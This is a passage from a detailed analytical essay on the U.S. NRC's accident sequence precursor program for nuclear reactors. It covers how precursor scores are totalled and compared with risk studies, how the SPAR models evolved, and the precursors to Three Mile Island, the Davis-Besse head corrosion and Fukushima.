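Mohammad Modarres, Harry Martz and Mark Kaminskiy reviewed the program's statistical methods in 1996. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to use each failure once. Analysts can estimate the disturbance's frequency from how often it has occurred and each train's failure probability from tests and real demands, then multiply these estimates. In the example this gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is correct. But the analyst must draw the accident sequence first, so the result is a PRA with new data and leaves out anything missing from the tree.

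Another approach keeps the scores but treats them as a random sample. Precursors arrive at random, each with a score drawn from some distribution, and the accident frequency is the arrival rate multiplied by the average score. This gives the same central estimate as before, with the same bias unless the analyst corrects the scores, but it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. A useful summary is the effective number of events:

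n(eff) = (p₁ + … + pₙ)² / (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

The effective number of events is 10 for ten events with equal scores, and about 1 if one event's score is much larger than the rest. Analysts read 19,400 reports to obtain the total for 1969 to 1979. The effective number for the 52 significant precursors of that period is 3.1, so the total is about as well supported as a count of three accidents.

A Bayesian method starts with a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence comes in. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) cites one that Johnson and Rasmuson developed in 1996 for estimating core damage frequency from precursors. The general idea is easy to show with actual accidents. Suppose an analyst trusts the *Reactor Safety Study* as much as a record of half an accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding the one accident in 432 gives:

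(0.5 + 1) / (10,000 + 432) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

An analyst who gave the study only as much weight as 1,000 reactor-years of experience would start from the same estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ but end at 7.3 × 10⁻⁴. The method makes explicit the disagreement over how much trust the study deserved, but cannot resolve it.

### The yearly index

The NRC later turned the sum into a yearly indicator, the ASP index. Analysts add up the scores of a year's precursors, including degraded conditions, and divide by that year's reactor-years. The index has the same unit as core damage frequency, which encourages people to compare the two, the comparison that caused so much trouble in 1982.

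The index had earlier been higher than predicted, but from 1993 to 2000 it averaged 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a fifth of the 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ average from the plants' own risk studies. NRC staff still called the comparison insufficient to verify the studies.

They were right to be cautious, because a single event could have changed the result. The period covers about 850 reactor-years, so at an average of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the scores add up to about 0.01. The 1994 drain-down at Wolf Creek accounted for nearly a third of that. Matching the plant studies would have required a total of about 0.05, which one more event with a score of 0.04 would have produced. The absence of such an event in eight years could mean that the studies were too pessimistic, but it could equally mean that most of the risk lies in events too rare to appear in that time.

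Because of double counting, the index should exceed the true frequency of the modeled sequences if the program catches every precursor. An index one-fifth of the predicted frequency therefore suggests that the risk studies were pessimistic, that the program missed or screened out events, or that the result was luck, and analysts cannot distinguish between these explanations using the index alone.

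More recent data have the same weakness. Two losses of grid power made up about 65 percent of the total for 2015 to 2024, so the decade's 74 precursors have an effective number of no more than about five.

### Estimates from accidents after Fukushima

Counting only real accidents avoids the need to score precursors. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three core damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or five if each Fukushima reactor is counted separately. That gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is four to ten times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure.

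The count should be five when estimating how often a reactor melts, but the three melts at Fukushima had a single cause, so they are not independent evidence. With three events in 15,000 reactor-years, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴, which just includes the study's 5 × 10⁻⁵. The count also leaves out partial melts at some early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, and combines the Soviet design at Chernobyl with American designs that work quite differently.

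The same paper concluded from a database of 99 events that the frequency of nuclear accidents costing more than a billion dollars had been underestimated about a hundredfold. That conclusion goes well beyond the core damage count. Cost depends on evacuation, cleanup and lost electricity as well as on the reactor, so the result is poor evidence about sequences missing from a core damage model.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses a larger database of 174 accidents to estimate that accidents causing more than 20 million dollars in damage occur 0.002 to 0.003 times per plant per year. This rate is similar to the disputed 1982 total, but many accidents this costly involve no core damage. The Fukushima accident, caused by a tsunami, accounts for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the database, so the average cost of an accident depends mainly on that one event.

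Pooling the world's accidents has one advantage over adding up precursors, because it counts a core melt whether or not any model contained the sequence that led to it. The disadvantage is that core melts accumulate slowly and each one is very expensive.

### Why a matching total does not show completeness

Suppose that a PRA includes accident sequences with a total frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year and omits others with a total of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Analysts then use the same model to score real events. Events on the included sequences receive sensible scores, which add up to about 10⁻⁵ a year after a correction for double counting. Events on the omitted sequences score low or are never counted as precursors, unless somebody notices the gap and changes the model. The precursor total therefore matches the prediction almost exactly, even though the actual accident frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, about five times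 either figure.

Errors can also cancel, so a model that overstates pump failures may give the right total even though it omits a whole class of fires. A mismatch doesn't show that the model left something out, either. In the 1982 dispute, most of the argument was about how fast crews could recover, and much of the excess came from one accident whose failures a PRA could readily have represented.

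The makeup of the 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ total is more informative than its size because it reveals gaps in the event trees. About 47 percent of the 1980–1981 estimate for pressurized-water reactors, the more common American type, came from sequences that the program's standard event trees could not easily represent. Cottrell and colleagues still found the dominant sequences generally consistent with those in PRAs, so many of these gaps were in the program's own simple trees.

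A clearer case is the loss of feedwater flow at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in May 1979. The plant afterwards forbade its operators to close the valves in all the recirculation loops at once. Basin and colleagues noticed that the plant's own PRA, then unpublished, did not include the event. The event had scored 0.016, less than 1 percent of the 1982 sum, so comparing totals could not have revealed the omission.

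## How findings changed the models

Only the owner of Oyster Creek could correct the omission in the plant's PRA. The NRC controls its own models and has replaced them several times since 1982. Particular events led to some corrections, but the largest additions came from planned development work and comparisons with the plants' own studies.

### From two sets of event trees to a model for each plant

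Sattison traces the early models, and the agency's later status papers continue the history:

| Events analyzed | Models | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1981 | Two sets of event trees, one for each reactor type | Four initiating events |
| 1984–1986 | Seven classes of plant | Separate trains within each safety system |
| 1987 | Classes of pressurized-water reactor doubled from four to eight | Batteries running down during a station blackout |
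| 1988–1993 | Eight classes in all | Failed seals on the reactor coolant pumps during a blackout |
| 1994–2000 | About 75 plant-specific models | Fault trees for each plant, ruptured steam generator tubes, control rods that fail to drop |
| From October 2000 | 72 SPAR models of a new generation | Uncertainty estimates |

A station blackout is the loss of both grid power and the plant's own emergency generators. The table omits the events of 1982 and 1983 because the program skipped them at first. Analysts began scoring them in 1994 with the models used for 1993, so the scores for 1981 and 1982 come from models several generations apart.

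More detailed models made it harder to apply a lesson from one plant to another. When several plants shared a set of event trees, correcting the trees corrected the models for all of them. With separate models, someone has to ask whether an event at one plant would have been worse at another. Taylor (1994), in an earlier paper also titled *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, told the Commissioners that this question was becoming harder to answer and potentially more useful.

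The models were much slower to cover new hazards and operating states. Analysts scored their first two events at shut-down reactors in 1990. In 2003 they were still devising methods for fires, floods, earthquakes and tornadoes one event at a time. In 2005, five plants had SPAR models that included external hazards, and in 2015 the NRC was still developing modules for fire, high winds and earthquakes. It finished adding earthquakes to every model in December 2017 and high winds in 2020, but as of October 2024 only 23 of the 67 models included fire.

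Coyne reports that the agency planned to extend fire modeling to more plants and to raise the number of models it updates each year from six to twelve. Updating all 67 models takes about 11 years at six a year, and between five and six years at twelve.

Failure rates are much easier to update than accident sequences. By 2005 the staff had an automated process for loading new data into all 72 models. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) assessed the emergency power systems of 93 reactors using models with the latest data. A model can therefore have current failure rates for every pump and generator but still lack an accident sequence that analysts have known about for years.

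### Thirty analyses, six lasting corrections

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives the best view of what individual events changed. It lists 30 analyses that the program carried out for precursors from 2010 to 2016, with any resulting improvement to the SPAR models or methods. They can be sorted as follows:

| Result | Analyses |
|---|---|
| No change to the model | 13 |
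| A change made for that analysis only | 7 |
| Work on methods, sensitivity tests or general knowledge | 4 |
| A correction that appears to be lasting | 6 |

The sorting takes some judgment, because the staff did not always write whether a change was permanent.

One of the six corrections followed an event in April 2013, when lightning cut grid power to both reactors at LaSalle. A pump that removes leftover heat failed to start because of a fault in its load sequencer, the device that starts equipment in order after a power loss. Analysts added the pump's dependence on the sequencer, which the model had left out.

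Two more model changes followed winter storms at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. After the first, in February 2013, analysts revised the event trees for lost power because they found the switchyard's batteries were a tighter limit than the model had assumed. After the second, in 2015, they corrected a rule that had credited the return of grid power even when a failed breaker would have kept it from reaching the plant.

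The other three corrections were mostly refinements, such as deleting unnecessary logic from a fault tree for Calvert Cliffs. So about three of the 30 analyses led to a lasting correction for a type of failure that the model had omitted or underrated.

The 2012 event at Byron, in which one phase of the grid supply broke, is not among the six. The diesel generators could not have supplied the safety equipment unless the operators first disconnected the faulty supply, and the score depended strongly on how likely the operators were to do so. Analysts changed the model to represent this, but only for that analysis, so the plant's ordinary core damage frequency would not have included this accident path afterwards.

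An event at one plant can also reveal a gap in the models of other plants. When Waterford shut down in June 2015, its electrical loads failed to switch quickly to another transformer. Waterford's model already included that failure, but analysts noted that most SPAR models did not.

Other programs prompted much broader revisions. Reyes reported in 2005 that NRC staff had improved the SPAR models at the request of the office that regulates operating reactors. They compared the models in detail with the owners' PRAs for 61 plants and fixed problems found during plant visits and trials of a new index of safety system performance.

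Comparing the two sets of models is a good way to find mistakes made in only one of them, but it cannot reveal an accident sequence that both omit. By 2005 their core damage frequencies differed by no more than 15 to 20 percent. This agreement is weak evidence that the models were complete, because the modelers shared much of the same knowledge.

### The 2003 blackout and the power-loss module

On 14 August 2003, a grid failure in the northeastern United States cut offsite power to nine reactors. Eight of the nine events became precursors, with scores from 4 to 30 in a million. By October 2005, the agency had completed a new module for loss of offsite power and station blackout and installed it in every SPAR model.

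The dates suggest a connection between the August 2003 blackout and the module. In March 2003, Travers listed the model work planned for the next year, and the list did not include such a module. The staff later used the module to estimate the risk of station blackouts as part of the agency's work on grid reliability. Drafts of two related studies, one on losses of offsite power and one on station blackouts, date from October 2004 and January 2005.

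Reyes credits the blackout with actions including inspections and efforts to make plants more aware of grid reliability before the summers of 2004 and 2005, but he does not attribute the module to it. The blackout probably increased demand for a better module, but that is an inference from the dates, and the 2005 paper does not document it.

Loss of offsite power was one of the four initiating events in the program's first trees, and analysts had been adding detail on blackouts since 1987. So even if the blackout did prompt the module, it led analysts to improve a part of the models that was already among the most developed, rather than revealing a missing sequence.

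### The drain-down and the shutdown models

The 1994 drain-down at Wolf Creek is a better test because it fell outside the models of its time. The NRC later built models of shut-down reactors, but Taylor had already listed models for shutdown events among the work still being planned in March 1994, six months before the drain-down.

Progress after the event was slow. In August 2000 a group of SPAR model users from across the agency completed a development plan that included shutdown models. By March 2003 the staff had interim versions for Byron and for two reactors at Millstone in Connecticut, and had reviewed another at the Surry plant in Virginia. They had completed 11 models by October 2005, when a possible conflict of interest involving their contractor, the Idaho laboratory, threatened to delay the rest.

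Travers and Reyes both attribute the work on shutdown models to the needs of the agency's model users. Neither connects it to the Wolf Creek drain-down, although Reyes includes that event in his list of unmodeled precursors. The drain-down may have strengthened the case for shutdown models, but these papers do not show that it led to them.

The corresponding standard for plants' own PRAs took even longer. In 2024, thirty years after the drain-down, Coyne still listed the engineering societies' standard for low-power and shutdown conditions among those the NRC wanted completed as a high priority.

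### Who can change a plant's own PRA

An NRC analyst who finds an accident path missing from the SPAR model can add it. The plant's PRA belongs to the plant's owner, and a finding can reach that PRA in three main ways.

The precursor analysis itself is the most direct way for findings to reach a plant's risk model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends the plant a preliminary version to review, and later a final version "for consideration as part of its operating experience program". The plant's engineers may then revise their probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), or conclude that a repair or a new procedure is enough.

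In practice, the review has often changed the agency's analysis instead. Plants first reviewed draft analyses for the events of 1992. They pointed out ways to save the core that the analysts had not credited, including extra pumps, standby power supplies and emergency procedures. According to Taylor, the new calculations lowered about two-thirds of the scores and cut their sum by about a factor of three. These corrections made the scores more realistic, but none of the comments he describes identified a way to damage the core that the analysts had missed.

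NRC and plant staff can also pass findings to each other when they compare models. By March 2003, NRC staff had visited plants' risk assessment offices to review 53 of the 72 SPAR models. The visits were mainly meant to check the agency's models, but they gave each side a chance to notice what the other had left out.

Precursor findings change risk models most slowly through PRA standards, which two American engineering societies write and the NRC endorses, sometimes with changes. Reviewers from outside a plant's PRA team check its PRA against the standard. When the plant uses its PRA to support a request, NRC staff concentrate on key assumptions and on important parts that did not meet the standard. A lesson from a precursor can therefore reach many plants through one standard, but only after the societies adopt the lesson and each plant applies it.

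The NRC can also address the hazard without changing any model. It ordered inspections of reactor vessel heads after Davis-Besse and issued two information notices after the feedwater fault at Point Beach. This often reduces the danger faster, but repairing one fault does not correct the assumption that kept it out of the model, and the same assumption may also leave out a different fault elsewhere.

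### Removing 23 precursors to compare years

Better models and wider searches change what the program counts, which makes it harder to tell whether plants are becoming safer. Sattison thought too much had changed by 1997 for anyone to infer overall risk trends from the program's reports. The agency starts its trend lines in 1993, partly because analysts began in 1992 to credit the additional equipment and procedures that plants had pointed out.

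The wider scope introduced around 2000 caused a similar break. To compare the years 1997 to 2004, the staff applied the older screening rules to the later events and removed 23 precursors, a step they called rebaselining. They then tested for trends, with and without certain groups of events:

| Fiscal years | Precursors removed | Trend in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2004 | None | No significant trend |
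| 1997–2004 | The 23 from the wider scope | Rising |
| 1997–2004 | The 23, all losses of offsite power and all cracked nozzles | No significant trend |
| 2001–2004 | None | No significant trend |
| 2001–2004 | All losses of offsite power | Falling |

The wider scope does not fully explain the rise after 1997, because the rate still rose without those 23 precursors. The rise disappeared only when the staff also removed 22 losses of offsite power and ten cases of cracked nozzles. Those 32 were about two-fifths of the roughly 82 precursors that remained after rebaselining. Removing the groups that grew most will usually flatten a rising trend, so the test shows where the increase came from but does not rule out a real increase.

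The choice of starting year matters just as much. The years from 1997 to 1999 had unusually few precursors, so a trend line that starts there is likely to rise. Starting in 1993 or 2001 gives no significant trend.

Rebaselining is a reasonable way to compare years, but it discards some of the best evidence about accident sequences missing from the models, because the older rules screened out hazards that many models also left out. The staff could instead have applied the newer rules to the earlier years, but they would have had to reread old reports and still could not have found faults that nobody was looking for at the time.

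### Old faults and new discoveries

Half of the degraded conditions the program counted from 1997 to 2004 had begun before fiscal year 1997, and 45 percent had begun before fiscal year 1993. Oconee and Cook together accounted for 56 percent of the conditions that predated 1997. The count can therefore rise because engineers are searching harder, at least at a few sites, even while the plants are getting safer.

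Suppose a fault adds 10⁻⁵ a year to the chance of core damage, and engineers find and repair it in its twentieth year. The actual risk is 10⁻⁵ higher each year until the repair, when it falls. The program's yearly index instead shows no increase for 19 years and then a spike of 10⁻⁵ in the year of the repair. Taylor described this problem in 1994.

The staff later avoided the spike with an integrated index, which counts a fault in every year it existed. This describes the past more accurately, but it makes recent years look too safe because some of their faults have not yet been found. Reyes warned that the agency therefore could not use the index for trends. The agency's report for 2017 nevertheless cited a decreasing trend in an index of the same name as evidence that its oversight was effective. If the staff still calculated it the same way, undiscovered faults may explain some of the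 decrease.

Old faults made up a smaller share of later discoveries. Of the 99 precursors from 2008 to 2017 that involved degraded conditions, 24 percent had existed for at least ten years. The figures for 1997 to 2004 are not directly comparable because they use fixed starting dates, so a fault that began in 1996 and was found in 1998 counted as old. The lower share may still mean that plants had already corrected much of their backlog of design errors. It could also mean that plants were no longer searching for such errors as hard as Cook and Oconee did in the late 1990s.

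The same doubt applies to the fall in the number of precursors, from 149 in 2008–2017 to 74 in 2015–2024. Plants sent 300 to 400 event reports a year around 2017 but only 165 in 2024. The screen also became narrower in one respect. In 2017 it admitted any event that the plant itself scored at one in 100 million or more, and by 2024 that limit was one in a million. However, the addition of earthquakes and high winds should have pushed scores up, which makes the fall more impressive.

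## What was known before Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse and Fukushima

A precursor is most useful when someone recognizes it in time to prevent the accident it resembles. Engineers at several organizations had studied the closest forerunner of Three Mile Island more than a year before the accident. At the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, workers found a hole in the reactor vessel head that had been growing unseen for years. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, floods had disabled pumps at a French plant and an Indian one.

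### The stuck valve of 1977

On the evening of 24 September 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse cut the feedwater to one of the reactor's steam generators. Less heat left the reactor, so its pressure rose and a relief valve opened. Because a relay was missing from its controls, the valve opened and closed about nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. Pressure fell, and the emergency cooling pumps started.

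The crew saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank whose level operators use to judge how full the cooling system is. The level was misleading because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water toward the open valve. After about three minutes the crew stopped the emergency pumps. According to NRC staff, the operators took about 20 minutes to trace the falling pressure to the relief valve and close the block valve, which isolates it. By then some 11,000 gallons of coolant had escaped as steam. The core was unharmed because the fuel gave off little heat after shutdown. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power and had accumulated the equivalent of just one day at full power.

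Eighteen months later, the relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open in the same way, but in a reactor at full power with well-used fuel. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not reduced the emergency cooling.

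### An analysis that nobody passed on

Both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the two reactors, investigated the 1977 event. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core and damaged fuel. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs its own reactors, separately analyzed how the pressurizer level could rise while pressure fell. His work reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

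The President's Commission found that none of these organizations told other plants what their operators should do. Three Mile Island's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

A precursor score might not have helped. When the program's analysts later scored the 1977 event, they gave it 10⁻³, the lowest score that counts as significant. The score was low partly because the plant's report had left out much of what the operators did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists another event at Davis-Besse that December, in which both auxiliary feedwater pumps failed during testing, at 3 × 10⁻², thirty times higher. On a ranked list in 1978, the forerunner of Three Mile Island would have been near the bottom.

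Sorting the same list by reactor design would have been more informative. The list has 16 significant precursors between January 1977 and the accident, and six of them happened at Babcock & Wilcox reactors, including one at Three Mile Island itself in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox had built about an eighth of the country's reactors, so about two would be expected by chance. Some of the excess may be due to the plants being new, since feedwater disturbances are more common in a reactor's first years, and three of the six were at Davis-Besse within months of its start. No program existed then to collect these events, but one could have found the cluster.

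### Tracing the event on the *Reactor Safety Study*

In July 1979 Congressman Morris Udall asked the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) what probability the *Reactor Safety Study* would have given the Davis-Besse event. Three ACRS fellows, Edward Abbott, John Bickel and William Kastenberg, answered in February 1980. They first traced the event on the study's event tree for disturbances, which Rasmussen's team had drawn for the Westinghouse-designed Surry plant in Virginia. The event matched a path that begins with a loss of feedwater, ends safely, and should occur about three times a year at an ordinary reactor.

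The fellows called such results meaningless. In a Babcock & Wilcox reactor of the time, any loss of feedwater opened the relief valve, and the Surry tree left out the chance that the valve would then fail to close. An analyst who scored the 1977 event on that tree would have recorded a routine disturbance, even though the sequence the tree left out had already begun.

The fellows then drew a tree for the right design and filled it in with the study's data and a few figures from the plants and the manufacturer:

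| Step | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of feedwater per year | 3 | 3 |
| Relief valve in service | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valve sticks open | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Crew cuts back emergency cooling | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Crew closes the block valve in time | 0.999 | – |
| Crew fails to close it in time | – | 0.125 |
| Frequency per reactor-year | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The 0.5 in the second row is there because plants kept the valve shut about half the time to stop it leaking or lifting. The figure for a sticking valve was realistic. The NRC counted about 150 relief valve openings at these plants, and in three of them the valve stuck open. That was often enough to cause a small loss of coolant roughly once in ten reactor-years unless somebody closed the block valve.

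The figures for the crew are much harder to defend. Following the *Reactor Safety Study*, the fellows took a 0.3 chance that one operator would make the mistake and cubed it for three operators, which gives 0.027. That treats the three as independent. But they had the same training and the same procedure, and the fellows themselves suspected that the procedure was at fault. If three people following one bad instruction count as a single chance of error, the two human steps become 0.3 and 0.5:

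3 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻³

That is one accident in about 150 reactor-years instead of one in 6,700. Engineers at the French utility Électricité de France also got a much higher figure for Three Mile Island when they linked the events through the operators' errors: 6 × 10⁻³, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁷ by the study's usual methods.

A separate NRC staff analysis, sent with the same letter, put the 1977 event on another event tree. The operators had stopped the emergency pumps after three minutes, but the staff counted emergency cooling as successful because the pumps had started and run. So even after the accident, the most important mistake could be recorded as a success on an event tree drawn specifically for these plants.

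The President's Commission criticized the NRC more than the study. It found that the study had analyzed small leaks like this one, had shown them to be much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on, and had implied that such an accident should be expected within the industry's 400 reactor-years. The last point seems too strong if it refers to core damage. The fellows used the study's own tree for small leaks to estimate a frequency of 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which gives about 0.3 accidents in 400 reactor-years, and only a minority of those years were at plants of this design. The commission was right that the study covered small leaks, but the study left out the route by which a Babcock & Wilcox reactor could so easily develop one.

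### A hole in the reactor head

The second Davis-Besse case came 25 years later. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. The plant's control rods pass into the reactor vessel through metal nozzles in its head, and coolant had been leaking through a crack in one of them. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the nozzle tipped over during repairs and came to rest against its neighbor, although the steel around it should have held it in place. Workers cleared away the boric acid, and on 7 March 2002 they saw a cavity in the steel.

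The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, roughly 3/16 inch thick, held back the reactor's pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) cites the owner's finding that the crack had most probably leaked for six to eight years.

Later that year, with the reactor empty of fuel, plant staff found two more faults. Loose debris and peeling paint in the containment building could have clogged the screen over the sump that supplies the emergency pumps after a loss of coolant. The debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps, whose bearings depended on the water they pumped. The pump design and some of the unsuitable coatings dated from the plant's construction.

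Signs of the leak had been visible for years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that during a shutdown in 1998, the owner, FirstEnergy, saw boric acid on the vessel head and blamed a leaking flange. A company spokesman said that some of the acid probably came from the flange, and that experience elsewhere suggested such deposits were "not necessarily a problem". By June 1999, filters on the containment's radiation monitors, which usually lasted a month, were clogging much faster. *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the plant's presentation to the NRC (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002), concluded that inadequate inspection of the head had prevented early detection.

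### What the models said about vessel heads and sumps

A hole in the vessel head drains the reactor much as a broken pipe does, and the plant's SPAR model already had event trees for small, medium and large losses of coolant. But the model took its frequencies from ordinary experience and could not represent a head that was slowly corroding. Two years before the hole was discovered, the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum complained in *Failing the Grade* (2000) that risk studies assumed aging did no damage and reactor vessels could not fail. This was a good criticism of the models, but he was thinking of vessels made brittle by radiation and did not predict that acid would corrode the head.

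The models also included sump failure. Every SPAR model of a pressurized-water reactor gave it a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a value taken from a 1989 study of the Sequoyah plant. The *Reactor Safety Study* had used 10⁻⁶ with hardly any explanation. It had also tested a value that differed by a factor of 100 and found no effect on the results, which would have given anyone who looked little reason to check the number further. To account for the debris at Davis-Besse, the NRC's analysts settled on a probability of 0.2 after a large loss of coolant, 4,000 times the standard value.

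### Estimating a failure with no data

No plant had a record of vessel heads corroding through, so the analysts could not look up a failure rate. They asked experts how large the cavity had probably been a year before its discovery and when the damage had started. The experts gave ranges, which the analysts combined with ranges for how fast the cracks and the cavity could grow. They then used a computer to generate many possible histories of the head, each ending with a cavity of some size in February 2002. For each history, they compared the remaining metal with the load on it to see whether the head would have burst and how large the opening would have been.

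The calculation follows the program's usual convention for successes and treats the cavity's final size as uncertain, even though workers had measured it. The lining held, but it could have failed if the leak had been slightly faster or the metal thinner.

| Size of the leak | Normal frequency per year | With the corroded head |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 |
| Medium | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
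| Large | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 |

These add up to a roughly one in five chance that the reactor would have lost coolant during the year. Two-thirds of the medium figure comes from another danger, that a cracked nozzle would shoot out of the head.

The sequence that contributed most to the score began with a large leak. The emergency systems would have worked at first, and then the sump would have clogged when the pumps needed it:

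0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8 × 10⁻³

The 0.8 is the chance that the clogging would make the pumps fail. This path makes up about three-quarters of the total ΔCDP of 6 × 10⁻³. Medium leaks followed by failure of the high-pressure pumps account for much of the rest.

Most of the danger came from having all three faults at once. The corroded head scores about 6 × 10⁻⁴ with a normal sump and normal pumps. The sump alone scores about 10⁻⁶, and the pumps alone score two or three times that. The separate scores add up to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the combined figure. The combined figure is higher because the sump and pumps matter only after a loss of coolant, which the hole in the head made far more likely. Inspectors had graded the three faults separately as Red, Yellow and White, and adding up those grades would not have shown the extra risk from the combination.

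The analysts conceded that the result was only as good as the experts' estimates. They could not calculate a proper error band, so they varied the assumptions instead. The combined score ranged from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻², excluding a case they considered unrealistic. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but every value in that range makes the event a significant precursor. Reyes reported that the staff began writing a formal procedure for such expert estimates in 2004 and were still testing it in October 2005, several months after the Davis-Besse analysis was final.

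### Why there was no score while the hole was growing

The precursor program analyzes a problem only after somebody has found it. Neither a stain on the vessel head with an accepted explanation nor a clogged filter on a radiation monitor is a failed safety system. Plants would probably not have reported either one as an event, and neither meets the criteria in today's first screen. The owner's first event report on the cracks and the cavity is dated April 2002. The precursor analysis is dated 31 January 2005, and the NRC issued it that March, three years after workers found the cavity.

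Faster analysis would not have solved this. By 2001 the NRC and the industry were worried that cracks running around a nozzle could let it shoot out of the reactor vessel head, but they did not expect leaks along a nozzle to eat away the head itself. The NRC let Davis-Besse run about six weeks longer than NRC staff had wanted before the plant inspected its nozzles. NIRS, an antinuclear group, argues that senior officials compromised safety by overruling the staff.

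For comparison with that decision, the 2005 analysis calculates the risk from six weeks of operation, counting only the known danger of a nozzle shooting out. The result is about six in a million, barely enough to count as a precursor. A six-week share of the full score would be about 700 in a million, more than a hundred times as much. The regulators could have calculated the risk correctly and still approved the delay, because the model behind the calculation contained the wrong way for the head to fail.

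Davis-Besse stood out in the program's record, although the record did not identify the fault. Seven of the program's significant precursors happened there, and no other reactor has had more than three from 1972 onward. But the last one before the hole was in 1985, so the warning was out of date. Plant risk models have no term for a plant's history of repeated serious trouble, and it is hard to say what an analyst should have done with the pattern after 16 years without another significant precursor.

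*Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy review, makes a fair comparison between the corroded reactor head and the two space shuttle accidents. Engineers had seen damaged seals and falling foam on earlier shuttle flights, while the corroded head was closer to a first of its kind. The review adds that the corrosion looks most like a first when one focuses on particular components in particular reactor designs, as, in its view, the NRC tends to do.

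### Floods in France and India

The precursors to Fukushima were two floods at plants in other countries, neither of which damaged a reactor core. On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the defenses of the Le Blayais plant in southwestern France. The flood disabled pumps in several safety systems at two of the plant's four reactors, and the storm also disrupted the plant's connections to the grid. On 26 December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded a seawater pump house at the Madras plant on India's southeastern coast, and the operators shut down the reactor that was running.

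At Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's grid power, and a tsunami of roughly 14 meters then flooded the diesel generators and switchgear, most of which were in basements. Three reactors melted down.

Neither flood could have entered the American program, which covers only domestic events, although the NRC strategy it supports calls for evaluating foreign events as well. France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, has its own precursor analysts, so a French score for Le Blayais may well exist. But that score would depend on the pumps, walls and flood levels at Le Blayais. Estimating the risk of a similar flood at a plant in Japan would require repeating the analysis with a model of that plant.

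That exercise would have shown that the basements were a weak point. In the small invented plant from the first section, a flood that cuts grid power and disables both diesel generators leaves the core dependent on the operators restoring power, which they fail to do one time in ten. If the water also ruins the switchgear, restoring power takes days, and the chance of core damage approaches 1. An analyst can calculate this without knowing how often tsunamis strike, because a conditional score sets the flood's probability to 1.

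The conditional score does not estimate how often floods occur, so an owner who doubts that one will come can ignore the score. A French river storm is almost no help in estimating how often large tsunamis reach the Pacific coast of Japan. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had better evidence in a long-term earthquake assessment that a Japanese government body published in 2002. In 2008 the company used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at the site, which was designed for about 6. By March 2011 it had asked for further study but built no new defenses. People inside the company therefore knew of the hazard, and a foreign precursor might at most have added some urgency.

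Japan also had a closer warning. In 2007, less than four years before the tsunami, an earthquake exceeded the design basis of the Kashiwazaki plant, which TEPCO owned along with Fukushima Daiichi. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses a rough precursor count based on international severity ratings. It found that events caused by natural hazards beyond the design basis, including this earthquake, raised the core damage estimate for Japan, Korea and India, which would otherwise have been close to the estimates for America and western Europe. The lesson that applied to Fukushima was about how engineers chose the design assumptions, and an event tree for earthquakes at Kashiwazaki would not show how they were chosen.

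Few American risk models covered external hazards at the time either, but if a flood like the one at Le Blayais had happened at an American plant, the program's analysts could have built a special model for it.

### One reactor at a time

The program also scores each reactor separately, which works for a failed pump but not for a tsunami, which can hit several reactors at once. The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also hit Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast, in what Wheatley and colleagues describe as a true near miss. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and that line and the crews' outstanding work kept all four reactors from core damage.

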